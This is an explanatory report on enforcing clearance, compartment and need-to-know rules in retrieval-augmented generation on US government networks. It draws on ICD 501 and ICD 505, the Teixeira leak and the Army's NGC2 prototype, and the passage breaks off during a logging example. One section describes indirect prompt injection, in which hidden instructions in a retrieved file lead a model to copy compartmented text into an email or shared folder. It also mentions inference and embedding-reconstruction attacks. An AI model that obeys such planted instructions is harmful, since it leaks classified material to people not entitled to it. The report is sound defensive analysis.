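# Enforcing need-to-know and compartment access in government retrieval-augmented generation

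## Clearances, compartments and how retrieval-augmented generation works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to answer. AI researchers at Facebook introduced RAG in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of RAG's security problems. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which does not normally include an agency's cables, test reports or personnel files. With RAG, the agency keeps those files in its own store and can update them without retraining the model.

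The US Defense Department already runs language models on classified work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the department was preparing to move all of that work off Anthropic's models by October. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that in August, after months of security testing, the department had added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work.

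Any retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tool that searches government files has a long-standing access problem because its users are not all allowed to read every file. Public government documents set out the rules on who may read what. Accounts of RAG on classified networks are scarce, and the fullest technical descriptions come from university researchers.

### Levels, compartments and handling restrictions

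The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels for the United States. Officials classify information as Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, as Secret if the damage would be serious, and as Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The order is still in force, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees classification, cited it as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

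A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with information up to a given level. It makes the person eligible for access, but the order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. Need-to-know is a determination that the person requires specific information to carry out, or help with, an authorised government function. The Obama administration gave this requirement its own waiver, which lets agencies drop it for historians, former presidents and some former senior officials. The waiver would be pointless if a clearance already established need-to-know. With paper files, whoever holds the document checks the other person's identity, clearance and need before handing it over. A RAG system has no such holder, so the check happens only if software makes it.

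Some information needs more protection than its classification level provides. A compartment is a named category of classified information open only to people formally admitted to it. The Department of the Air Force's *Information Security Program* (2021), which reprints the Pentagon's manual on marking documents, covers two families of compartments. One, sensitive compartmented information, is intelligence about, or derived from, sources, methods and analytical processes. It has three published control systems, HCS (for human intelligence), SI (special intelligence) and TALENT KEYHOLE, which can contain compartments and sub-compartments. Unpublished systems also exist, and the manual directs anyone who meets an unfamiliar marking to ask a security officer. A program that reads markings likewise should not skip codes it does not recognise, because it would drop a compartment without anyone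 noticing.

The other family consists of special access programs. Unless the President authorises otherwise, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create one. They may do so only where a statute requires it, or after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access will not protect it. The order also requires the number of people admitted to be reasonably small. For deciding who may read a file, a special access program works like any other compartment.

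Compartments are independent of classification levels. SIPRNET, a military network, carries Secret information but is not accredited for compartmented intelligence. The Department of the Air Force counts a file marked SECRET//SI on SIPRNET as a spill, even though the network is allowed to carry Secret information. A spill is the appearance of classified information on a system, or before a person, not authorised for it.

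Dissemination restrictions add conditions on where information may go next. Two of them matter most for RAG:

- NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") bars release in any form to foreign governments, international organisations or foreign nationals without the originator's approval.
- ORCON ("originator controlled") requires the originator's consent before recipients pass the information beyond the agencies that first received it. It also covers extraction. Recipients may work ORCON material into a briefing or other product only if that product goes to the original recipients.

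ORCON is an exception to the default rule that one agency may pass classified information to another without asking the originator. The marking shows that a distribution list exists but does not name the recipients, so software that reads only the marking cannot tell who may receive the information.

A document's marking combines its classification level, compartment and dissemination controls in one string. For example, TOP SECRET//SI-GAMMA//ORCON/NOFORN means Top Secret, in the GAMMA compartment of special intelligence, originator controlled, and closed to foreign nationals.

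Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is outside the three classification levels. It is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to handle with safeguards or limits on distribution. A tool approved only for unclassified work could therefore hold text that some of its users should not see.

### The read rule and need-to-know

Levels and compartments reduce to a short formal rule, which predates language models by decades. The usual source is the Department of Defense (1985), whose *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* set security criteria for government computers. A user with level Lu and a set of compartments Cu may read a document with level Ld and compartments Cd only if:

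**Lu ≥ Ld and Cd ⊆ Cu**

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The user must hold every compartment on the document, and a higher clearance does not make up for a missing compartment. Every user passes the second test for a document with no compartments.

Two hypothetical analysts, Reyes and Chen, have Top Secret clearances. Reyes has access to the compartment ALPHA, and Chen has access to both ALPHA and BRAVO. Their agency's store holds four documents.

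| Document | Label | Reyes | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Secret | Passes | Passes |
| D2 | Top Secret, ALPHA | Passes | Passes |
| D3 | Top Secret, BRAVO | Fails: no BRAVO | Passes |
| D4 | Secret; the file came from outside the agency | Passes | Passes |

The rule contains the words "only if", so passing it is necessary for access but does not grant it. Suppose Chen moves from a job that depends on D2 to one that has nothing to do with it. Chen's clearance is the same, so are Chen's compartments, and so is the label on D2. The read rule gives the same answer as before, but Chen has lost the need-to-know. A fuller condition has a third term:

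**Lu ≥ Ld and Cd ⊆ Cu and N(u, d, t)**

Here N(u, d, t) is true if user u needs document d for the work assigned to that user at time t. N depends on Chen's job, so nobody can determine it from the label on D2. Dissemination restrictions add terms, such as a nationality check for NOFORN.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is a way to implement conditions of this kind in software. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) wrote the definition that NIST, the US standards institute, gives to federal agencies. Under ABAC, a system grants or refuses a request by applying a rule to attributes of the user, the document, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding circumstances. NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC* describes the same elements and allows an attribute to be any characteristic that can be defined and given a value.

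Chen's user attributes would include clearance, compartments, nationality and current assignment. D2's document attributes would be its level, compartments, restrictions and perhaps a project name. The environment attributes might be the time of the request and the network it came from. An agency could then allow Chen to read D2 only if the read rule holds, D2's project appears among Chen's current assignments, and the request comes from a network accredited for ALPHA.

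This is a real improvement over checking clearances alone, but it has two weaknesses. The attributes have to be current, so if the personnel office takes two weeks to record Chen's move, Chen keeps access for those two weeks. The project name also only approximates need-to-know, which concerns specific information. Someone assigned to a project rarely needs every file in it.

### What happens to a document on its way to an answer

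A RAG system copies, splits and transforms documents, and each new version needs its own machine-readable label stating the classification level, compartments and handling restrictions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from the original sources to the delivered response. D3, the BRAVO file that Reyes may not read, illustrates the process.

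During ingest, the system copies D3 out of its home repository and extracts the text. The repository's access controls still protect the original, but they do not apply to the extracted text unless the software copies them too. The text may still include the words TOP SECRET from the top of each page, but an access rule cannot test them until a program turns them into a field.

The system divides the text into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as units. Mu and colleagues note that large chunks bury the main point, while small ones break up the meaning. In classified documents, each paragraph starts with its own classification in brackets, which a chunk could inherit. But a chunk that begins partway through a paragraph lacks that marking, and one that spans two paragraphs needs the higher of their classification levels and the compartments of both. Giving every chunk the whole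 document's label avoids these problems but restricts D3's unclassified paragraphs along with the rest. The Department of the Air Force manual addresses a much older version of the problem. It requires that a segment removed from a fan-folded computer printout for separate use be marked as a document in its own right.

**Embed.** A second model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. People cannot read the list, but Mu and colleagues include, among the threats to RAG, attacks that reconstruct the original data from embeddings. The embedding of a BRAVO passage should therefore have the same protection as the passage, although the list of numbers has no place for a label.

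**Index.** The system stores the embedding in a searchable index, usually with the chunk's text or a pointer to it. The index includes the chunk's label only if the builders added fields for it and filled them in. Ron Wilcom, an executive at the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, argues in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* that every chunk needs tags for classification, caveats, compartments, source system and existing access lists. He prefers one index with strong attribute-based filtering to the common practice of building a separate store for each category, which duplicates data and loses context. This is a contractor's opinion without test results to support it, and he doesn't mention that a search of a separate store without BRAVO material cannot return any. Copied labels also go out of date. If an official upgrades D3 next month, the index will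 hold the old label until somebody refreshes it.

**Search.** Reyes types a question. The system embeds the question too, and looks for the chunks whose embeddings lie closest to it. One common measure is cosine similarity. For a question q and a chunk v, it is:

**cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)**

The result is higher when the two lists of numbers point in more similar directions. The formula does not include Lu, Ld, Cu or Cd, so if a passage from D3 fits the question best, it ranks first for both Reyes and Chen. A reranking model then usually reorders the top candidates by meaning, again without using their labels, and the system keeps the best few.

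A retrieval filter has to apply the access rule by removing chunks the user may not read before any text reaches the model. Its absence would matter even if Reyes never asked a question that retrieved those chunks, because the Obama administration defined access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". On a plain reading, an unfiltered index gives Reyes that opportunity from the day it opens.

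A query can itself contain compartmented information. If Chen asks about something known only from BRAVO, the query and any log that records it need BRAVO's protection.

**Assemble the context.** The system joins the surviving chunks from D1, D2 and D4 to the question and its own instructions in one long prompt. The builders can include each passage's label, but the model receives it as more text, so the label cannot enforce access restrictions. Under the order, a collection of unclassified facts may also be classified if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone. The Department of the Air Force manual gives the example of unclassified training schedules that together reveal when a unit will be ready for operations, which is Confidential. A search tool that gathers related passages is well suited to producing such collections, and a filter that examines chunks one at a time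 will pass every item.

In the generation step, the model writes an answer, which is a new text that nobody has labelled. The rules on derivative classification were written with people in mind, but they cover this case fairly well. They apply to paraphrasing, restating or "generating in new form" information that is already classified. Whoever marks the new text must carry forward the sources' markings, list the sources and identify themselves by name and position. Under the Pentagon's rules for electronic messages, the individual remains responsible for the markings even when software adds them.

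The manual also covers pages that a database generates in response to a query. If the system can determine the correct marking for the result, it must display it. Otherwise, the page takes the highest classification in the data source and carries a warning, and nobody may use it as a basis for classifying other documents. Under this fallback, an answer drawn entirely from D1 in the example would be marked Top Secret because D2 and D3 are in the store. That is safe but of little use to an analyst who needs to send a Secret answer to a colleague with a Secret clearance. To mark the answer more precisely, the system needs a record of which chunks went into it and what their labels were, so every earlier step must preserve the labels.

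### Three ways to fail

The most obvious failure is that a user receives forbidden text. Reyes asks a question, the filter is missing or D3's label is wrong, and the BRAVO passage reaches the model. The model can disclose the passage without quoting it. In the scenario that Wilcom describes for Federal News Network, the analyst sees only a tidy summary, never the original document, and the summary is itself a spill. Government rules are stricter here than some of the research on RAG. Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge as content that may support an answer so long as the answer does not reveal more than policy permits. That definition does not suit D3 and Reyes, because a paraphrase of classified information is still classified, though it might suit a company chatbot that uses internal notes to advise customers.

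A user may also infer forbidden facts without receiving any forbidden passage. If the system replies that it cannot show Reyes the BRAVO report on a subject, Reyes learns that BRAVO has a report on it. The intelligence community has separate rules on who may know that a document exists. Repeated questions can reveal more. Researchers have built attacks that study a system's answers to test whether a record is in a private store. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues sorted, 16 mainly concern inferring or extracting private content. A perfect retrieval filter would stop Reyes from learning about D3 in this way if the system behaved exactly as it would without D3, but it would not stop Reyes from drawing conclusions by combining D1, D2 and D4.

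In the remaining kind of failure, the system sends text that the user may read to a place where it isn't allowed. Suppose Chen may read all four documents, but the author of D4, the file from outside, hid instructions in it. Chen then asks a question that retrieves passages from both D3 and D4. If the model follows the hidden instructions as though Chen had given them, it may copy BRAVO material into an email, a web link or a shared folder that Reyes can open. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can happen even when the filter applies the read rule correctly, because that rule doesn't restrict where the text goes after Chen receives it.

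## The US intelligence community's rules on discovering and reading documents

The US intelligence community's rules distinguish between letting Reyes know that D3 exists and letting Reyes read it. The main rule is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 501, which dates from January 2009 according to *Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' index of the published rules. Discovery means learning that an item exists. Access, which the directive calls "dissemination or retrieval", means getting its content. The director of national intelligence, who heads the community, issues the directives, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) adds more detailed policy guidance (ICPG).

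### The argument over sharing

ICD 501 followed years of argument about how much the agencies should share with each other. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA had not passed the names of suspected terrorists to the Federal Aviation Administration and Customs, and that the FBI had not sent a warning from its St. Louis office to any other agency. The WMD Commission's *Information sharing* (2005) cited those findings and added that early reports questioning the credibility of Curveball, an intelligence source for the failed assessment of Iraq's weapons, had not circulated widely among analysts. The commission blamed policy more than technology. Collectors behaved as though they owned their information, and they were held accountable for security failures but not for failing to share.

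The commission also argued that a rigid need-to-know rule cannot work on a network, because whoever posts a report cannot know which users will need it. It wanted everything on Intelink, the community's classified counterpart to the web, to be broadly available to users cleared to see it, subject to privacy rules. In the notation used for Chen and Reyes, this keeps the read rule but drops N, the need-to-know term, for most documents.

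The same commission warned that even an accidental disclosure can get agents killed, or ruin a technical system that cost billions of dollars and took more than a decade to build. It therefore accepted that the most sensitive material should be held by limited groups, sometimes lists of named people. Anyone else who searched for that material would learn that it existed and get a contact who could decide quickly on access. The commission conceded that sometimes even a brief catalogue summary would be too sensitive to share widely.

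The public evidence is lopsided because inquiries documented particular warnings that led to no action, while the commission described the dangers of wider sharing in general terms. An agency that lost a source through wider sharing would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported in November that sharing with Congress and across the government had slowed and at times stopped. Officials told them that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, an analytical group within ODNI, although one official said it had recently resumed co-authoring some. A CIA spokesperson responded that the agency "participates fully" in the council's process, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*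 (2026). Better access rules in a search tool would not have helped much here, because such a tool can retrieve only assessments that have been written.

### One request, from discovery to dispute

ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (ICPG 501.2, 2009) sets out the procedure for getting from discovery to access. It covers "authorized" intelligence personnel who seek information for an assigned mission need, and they must state their role and that need.

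An item's steward is the official who decides whether personnel may receive it. Stewards must make as much information as possible available for automated retrieval upon discovery. Personnel must request any information they discover that could contribute to their mission. Discovering an item does not count as requesting it.

People can only discover data that has been catalogued. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Data Management*, the 2024 directive known as ICD 504, requires agencies to describe all their data in a common catalogue. They must also apply common tags to new electronic data, and to older data where practicable.

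Suppose another agency produced D3 and Reyes finds its catalogue entry. Reyes writes to the steward and copies two Sensitive Review Boards, one from each agency. Each board is a small group of senior officers whom their agency normally clears for all information so that they can judge such disputes.

The steward must presume that N is true, accepting Reyes's account as satisfying need-to-know unless the steward has specific information to the contrary. To refuse, the steward must give specific facts in writing showing that the risk of release significantly outweighs Reyes's mission need, or that release would break a statute, a court order or guidelines approved by the Attorney General. This presumption suits honest analysts but would be weak protection against an insider such as Jack Teixeira, the airman who leaked classified documents online.

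ODNI does not list a missing compartment as a separate ground for refusal. But the read rule would still apply after a decision in Reyes's favour, so someone would have to admit Reyes to BRAVO or prepare a version of D3 without the BRAVO material.

If the steward refuses, the dispute can go all the way to the director:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, with written reasons | Steward | 10 business days from the request |
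| Consult Reyes and decide whether to dispute | Reyes's board | 5 business days from receiving the reasons |
| Review the refusal jointly | Both boards | 7 business days from the start of the dispute |
| Refer an unresolved dispute upwards | Both boards | 3 business days |
| Check the file and forward it | ODNI's Senior Review Group | 15 business days |
| Issue a written decision | Director of National Intelligence | No limit |

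If every step takes its full time, the file reaches the director after 40 business days (eight weeks). A dispute over legal restrictions gets another 10 business days. Reyes can ask for a faster review if, for example, lives are at risk. The boards can also agree on a partial or sanitised version, which is probably the most useful outcome for a case like D3.

### Information exempt from discovery

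Some information never appears in the common catalogue. Under ICPG 501.1, an agency head may recommend that the director exempt information from discovery. Under ODNI's ICD 504, agencies may list exempt data in a separate catalogue.

An exemption hides the information from ordinary analysts but normally not from the review boards. ODNI's dispute procedure lets board members request exempt information on behalf of particular colleagues and dispute a refusal through the same steps. An agency head who wants to withhold the information from board members too must give the director a compelling justification.

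If D3 were exempt, Reyes would have no way to know about it and so could not request it. Reyes would depend on a board member who knew about both D3 and Reyes's assignment and saw the connection.

### Attributes for people and for software

ODNI's *Attribute-Based Authorization and Access Management* (2010), or ICPG 500.2, requires intelligence agencies to use attributes to authorise and manage access. The two-page document names no user attributes, not even clearance or nationality. The community's chief information officer issues standards for identifying and maintaining attributes, and each agency maintains its own attributes. These must come from authoritative sources, stay accurate and current, and support ICD 501. An agency that took two weeks to record Chen's change of job would not be keeping its attributes current.

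The guidance covers access by "personnel or processes", which includes RAG retrieval software because it is a process that opens documents. Suppose the software's account may read all four documents in the store. If the repository checks only that account, it will release D3, and the software can show the text to Reyes whether or not Reyes may read it. The system needs to check Reyes's attributes as well as those of the software's account. ODNI did not specify how to combine the two.

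Agencies also have to track what people and software find. ODNI's *Fine Access Control*, a page on a technical specification for access decisions, describes a requirement to audit both discovery and access. A RAG system should therefore log each notice that a restricted document exists, as well as each passage it retrieves.

### What a RAG system could return for D3

Under the 2009 procedure, the steward can decide whether to grant access after someone finds an item and before they read it. A generated answer leaves no time for that decision. This isn't a problem if the steward has already approved automated retrieval for people with Reyes's attributes, which could be done for much of an agency's store. D3 is harder because Reyes may be entitled to know that it exists but not to read it.

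It could return nothing, which is the only response that conforms if D3 is exempt from discovery. This protects D3 only if nothing else in the search results reveals that it exists, which is difficult to achieve. But if D3 is discoverable, returning nothing defeats the purpose of ICD 501, because Reyes never learns that there is a document to request. An ordinary retrieval filter returns nothing for documents the user may not read, so it can enforce the read rule perfectly and still break the discovery rule.

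A notice with a contact fits the directive better. The system would tell Reyes that a restricted document may be relevant and name the steward's office. The notice reveals that D3 exists, and because it responds to a question, it can reveal more than a catalogue entry would. If Reyes asks whether a particular factory shut down in March and the notice appears, Reyes has some reason to think that BRAVO holds information about the factory. Reyes might learn more by changing the month and asking again. To limit this, the steward could write a fixed catalogue entry, and the system could match questions against only that entry, not the text of D3. The notices could then reveal no more than the entry does.

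The remaining possibility is a releasable summary, which corresponds to the sanitised content that the boards may agree on. Reyes would get something usable and would learn only what the steward had approved, including any hint that a fuller version exists. The steward would have to approve the summary in advance, and the system would store it as a separate document with its own label. The model should not write the summary when Reyes's question arrives, because it would have to read D3 first, and Reyes would see the result before anyone with authority had checked it.

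To choose correctly among these, the software needs a record of whether D3 is exempt, discoverable or open to automated retrieval. It can't determine this from the level and compartments on D3's label, so the index needs a separate field for it, which the steward has to keep current.

### What the AI directive adds

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the amended text of that directive, requires access to data for AI, and people's access to what AI produces, to follow the "responsibility to provide" principle in the older ICD 501. Exemptions under ICPG 501.1 still apply, so an agency cannot use this principle to justify putting exempt files into a general search tool.

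Designers must also make AI comply with the handling requirements of the data it analyses and carry them forward "as appropriate and feasible". Agencies must keep inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable. Traceability provides the record of sources needed to mark a RAG answer correctly, but the qualifications give agencies a lot of leeway. An agency whose software loses the labels during chunking could argue that keeping them was not feasible.

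ICD 505 has a more definite rule for marking outputs. Each agency's chief AI officer determines whether an AI system could reasonably reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its output takes the highest classification and the most restrictive controls of that data, unless established classification guidance supports a different marking. If it could not, staff classify the output as they would comparable material produced without AI.

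The directive does not define "exposed", and the effect on RAG depends on what the term covers. If it covers everything in the index, an answer drawn only from D1 would by default take the markings of the whole store, including BRAVO, and Reyes could not read it. This resembles the Pentagon's fallback for database pages. If the term covers only the passages placed in the prompt, the same answer could stay Secret. The narrower reading is more workable, but it is safe only if the filter removes D3 before the model runs and the model keeps nothing from other users' sessions. A model trained on D3 would be exposed under either reading.

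### Whether the rules still stood in late 2026

The Trump administration at first kept ICD 505, with technical amendments. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reported that it rescinded and replaced the Biden-era NSM-25. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* adds that the memorandum requires new policy on governing AI in national security systems.

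The withdrawal of NSM-25 removed the basis for part of ICD 505, because ODNI took the directive's minimum risk practices, restrictions on use and impact assessments from NSM-25 and a companion framework. The provisions on marking outputs and carrying forward handling rules do not cite NSM-25, so they remain largely intact.

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed ICD 501 and ICD 505 in July 2026. The companion list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance*, included guidance 500.2, 501.1 and 501.2, under a notice that intelligence policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists marks several other directives as rescinded but none of these. There is no public sign that any of these documents has been replaced, although the lists would not show a change made after July. Jay Clayton took office as director on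 3 August, according to ODNI's *Leadership*. Further revision is likely because the U.S. Code requires the director to review or revise the community's AI policies every year.

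## Two failures of need-to-know: the Teixeira leak and the Army's NGC2 prototype

Under ICD 501, an analyst who wants a restricted document has to state a mission need and wait for a steward's decision. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Air National Guard, read intelligence reports for months without stating a need. In 2025 an Army technology official warned that a prototype battlefield network would similarly let any authorised user read information without stating a need for it.

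Teixeira browsed websites on a classified network, and the Army's memo warned about a platform for sharing data, so neither case was a RAG failure. But a RAG system built on either network would have had the same gap, because the software checked whether people could log in but not whether they needed what they opened. The evidence on both cases comes from government, although the Army's memo is public only through press reports.

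### What Teixeira's job let him read

The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691)* (2023) covers Teixeira's unit, the 102nd Intelligence Wing in Massachusetts. Teixeira passed his background check for Top Secret and compartmented information in June 2021. He maintained classified systems, including JWICS, the network that carries intelligence at that level. The access he had for this work also let him read the intelligence on JWICS.

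The investigators wrote that technicians need access to a system to maintain it, but do not need the intelligence stored there. In the notation used for Chen and Reyes, N was false for the reports Teixeira was reading, but he could still open them on JWICS.

The FBI assessed that Teixeira began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, around February 2022. At first he posted paragraphs he had rewritten. By January 2023 he was posting photographs of documents with Top Secret markings, some of which gave troop locations in a war then under way. He later pleaded guilty, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

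Teixeira's unit encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings, under the slogan "know your why", so that they would understand the mission their networks supported. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General judged these briefings improper. They gave technicians more highly classified information than they needed and left colleagues unsure when to question someone's need-to-know. Some personnel believed that a clearance and a JWICS account entitled them to read anything on the network.

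The investigators also criticised most guidance for making need-to-know the responsibility of whoever grants access, which they called insufficient now that so much classified information is digital. Some standards for compartmented information also require readers to acquire only what they need for their work. That helps with careless readers, but Teixeira carried on after his supervisors twice ordered him to stop.

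### Four warnings and the Pentagon's response

Colleagues noticed Teixeira's behaviour on four occasions:

| Date | What colleagues saw | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Made no written record |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and copying something onto a sticky note | Told him to shred the note, wrote a memo and ordered him to stop research he had no need for |
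| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with what seemed to be compartmented information | Ordered him to "cease and desist" and wrote a second memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a third memo, then gave security officials a heavily minimised account |

Nobody verified what the note said or whether Teixeira shredded it. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people knew they had to report him and deliberately did not. Some unit members feared that security officials might "overreact". A full report from any of the three might have shortened the leak by several months.

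Technical monitoring was weak too. Teixeira's three-person crew was sometimes alone in the building on night shifts, when its main duties were watching the air conditioning and answering phones. The unit did not monitor print jobs, so anyone on the shift could print large numbers of documents from JWICS without detection.

In a memorandum of 17 April 2023, four days after Teixeira's arrest, the Department of Defense (2023) ordered its components to validate the clearance and need-to-know of anyone requesting classified information. Components outside the intelligence community had to review whether each person with access to compartmented information still needed it. All components had to check their access controls, audit capability and monitoring of users on classified networks, and follow "least privilege", meaning that each account gets only the access its user's work requires. They had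 until 2 May to report their findings.

Checking people who request information would have missed Teixeira, since he requested nothing. Least privilege would have helped more, if JWICS could separate permission to maintain a server from permission to read the files on it. The department also said it might allow printing on JWICS only by exception. That would have made it harder for him to photograph documents at home, but would not have stopped him from retyping them.

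### The Army's memo on NGC2

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's project to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote a memo about its security. The trade publication Breaking Defense first reported the memo in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

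*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) quotes Chiulli as writing of the Army's NGC2 prototype, "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or operational need, and the platform did not log what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting access without detection.

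The NGC2 prototype had weaker access control than JWICS, where Teixeira at least had a Top Secret clearance. The prototype applied neither the read rule nor the need-to-know check (N). Stone reported no misuse, but without a log the Army would have struggled to detect any.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said that normal development work had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir replied that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", but Chiulli was assessing the whole system, including other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone in early October that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. He said the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. According to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, the Army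 also said its fixes let a test go ahead on 15 September without delay.

These replies are plausible for code flaws, which engineers can often patch quickly. Restricting each user to the right data takes longer because it requires labeled data and reliable user attributes. Later that October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a senior Army network official, still described both as goals. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that he asked, "How do we get attribute-based access control?" and then asked how to tag and label the data.

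### The programme through 2026

The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the draft defence bill would withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army secretary reported to lawmakers. In June 2026 the Army nevertheless chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, the part of NGC2 that supplies data to its applications. Anduril would work with Palantir and the software firm Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). After a large desert exercise in July, officials declared NGC2 ready to scale, although the general whose division tested it called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

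By then NGC2 had more than 40 applications. Officials told reporters that each one went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it. These measures substantially address Chiulli's complaint about unverified software and suggest that the Army can now see more of what happens on the platform, but they don't determine which data a particular soldier may open.

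That question becomes more pressing as NGC2 spreads. In October 2026 Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. Lawrence's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) reported that the contract would begin with I Corps, which is oriented to the Pacific. I Corps units work with allied forces, so the platform has to enforce restrictions such as NOFORN as well as clearances. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had no detailed schedule for doing so and no estimate of the lifetime cost.

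### Carrying the user's identity to the document store

A RAG system can have much the same problem with who sees what that Chiulli complained about. This happens when the search application answers questions under its own account, which must be able to read every file to build the index.

Suppose Reyes asks which company supplies a certain factory, and only D3, the BRAVO file, has the answer:

1. Reyes signs in, and the application confirms who Reyes is.
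2. The application sends the question to the document store under its own account, which has Top Secret access and both compartments.
3. The store applies the read rule to that account. All four documents pass, and a passage from D3 ranks first.
4. The application places the passage in the prompt, and the model names the supplier.
5. Reyes reads BRAVO information in an ordinary sentence.

The store applied the rule correctly, but it checked the application's access instead of Reyes's. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. Telling the model to keep BRAVO material from Reyes would be a poor remedy, because the passage would already be in the prompt and its secrecy would depend on the model following the instruction.

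The store should check both Reyes and the application. If La and Ca are the application's level and compartments, the store should release a document only if:

**min(Lu, La) ≥ Ld and Cd ⊆ (Cu ∩ Ca) and N(u, d, t)**

The symbol ∩ gives the compartments that the user and the application both hold. Reyes has ALPHA and the application has ALPHA and BRAVO, so only ALPHA counts and D3 fails. Checking the application also matters because, if Chen used a tool approved only for Secret material, the tool should not receive a Top Secret file, even if Chen is cleared for Top Secret.

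The sign-in service can issue a signed, short-lived token stating who the user is, and the application can send it with each query. The store verifies the signature and looks up the user's current attributes itself. A plain username would not be enough because a faulty or compromised application could put Chen's name on Reyes's question. The language model should not supply the identity either, because text in a prompt could influence what it writes.

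The identity can also get lost between queries. Many applications save answers to common questions to avoid running the model again. If Chen asks about the factory and Reyes then asks the same thing, a shared cache could give Reyes the BRAVO answer without searching the store. The application therefore has to check the sources of a saved answer against each new reader's permissions. Similarly, if Chen schedules a search for a weekly briefing and then changes jobs, the application should run it with Chen's current attributes, not those from the day Chen created it.

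Townes, an Army official, raised a related concern in an interview sponsored by Okta, which sells identity software (Federal News Network, 2025). Townes said the Army might lose sight of users' actual identities if it let the owners of individual systems handle authentication. The Army's central programme can manage access for all authorised Defense Department users and has a "kill switch".

A recent audit of Customs and Border Protection shows the danger of a powerful shared account, though it did not concern RAG. Inspectors found that 76,000 network users could reach one highly privileged service account (Jamison, 2026, *DHS OIG Finds CBP IT Access Control Deficiencies*). Any of them could have changed passwords and permissions, or taken over accounts with access to law enforcement and biometric data. Of the employees who had changed jobs within the agency, 17 percent kept access they no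 longer needed. In a RAG system, the store would have given those employees too much data even if their tokens identified them correctly.

I Corps expects disrupted communications on the battlefield, so a data store there may be unable to look up a soldier's attributes. It can refuse the query, which might deprive a unit of information it urgently needs, or rely on attributes saved earlier, which might be wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to accept recently saved attributes for ordinary operational data but not for compartmented files.

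Passing the user's identity along would not have stopped Teixeira, whose account was genuine. A RAG system also has its own technicians, who may be able to bypass the application's checks by reading the index directly. Their maintenance accounts should not give them access to the stored text.

### What an investigator needs from the log

The NGC2 prototype also lacked a record of what users did. A RAG system needs to log more than the files users open, because they may read only the answer. For each query, the log should contain its text, the user's attributes at that moment, the chunks the system returned and withheld, and the answer.

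Suppose that on 12 June an official discovers that chunk 7 of D1, a Secret document with no compartments, contains BRAVO information. The system has been treating it as ordinary Secret text. An investigator searches the log for that chunk and finds three entries:

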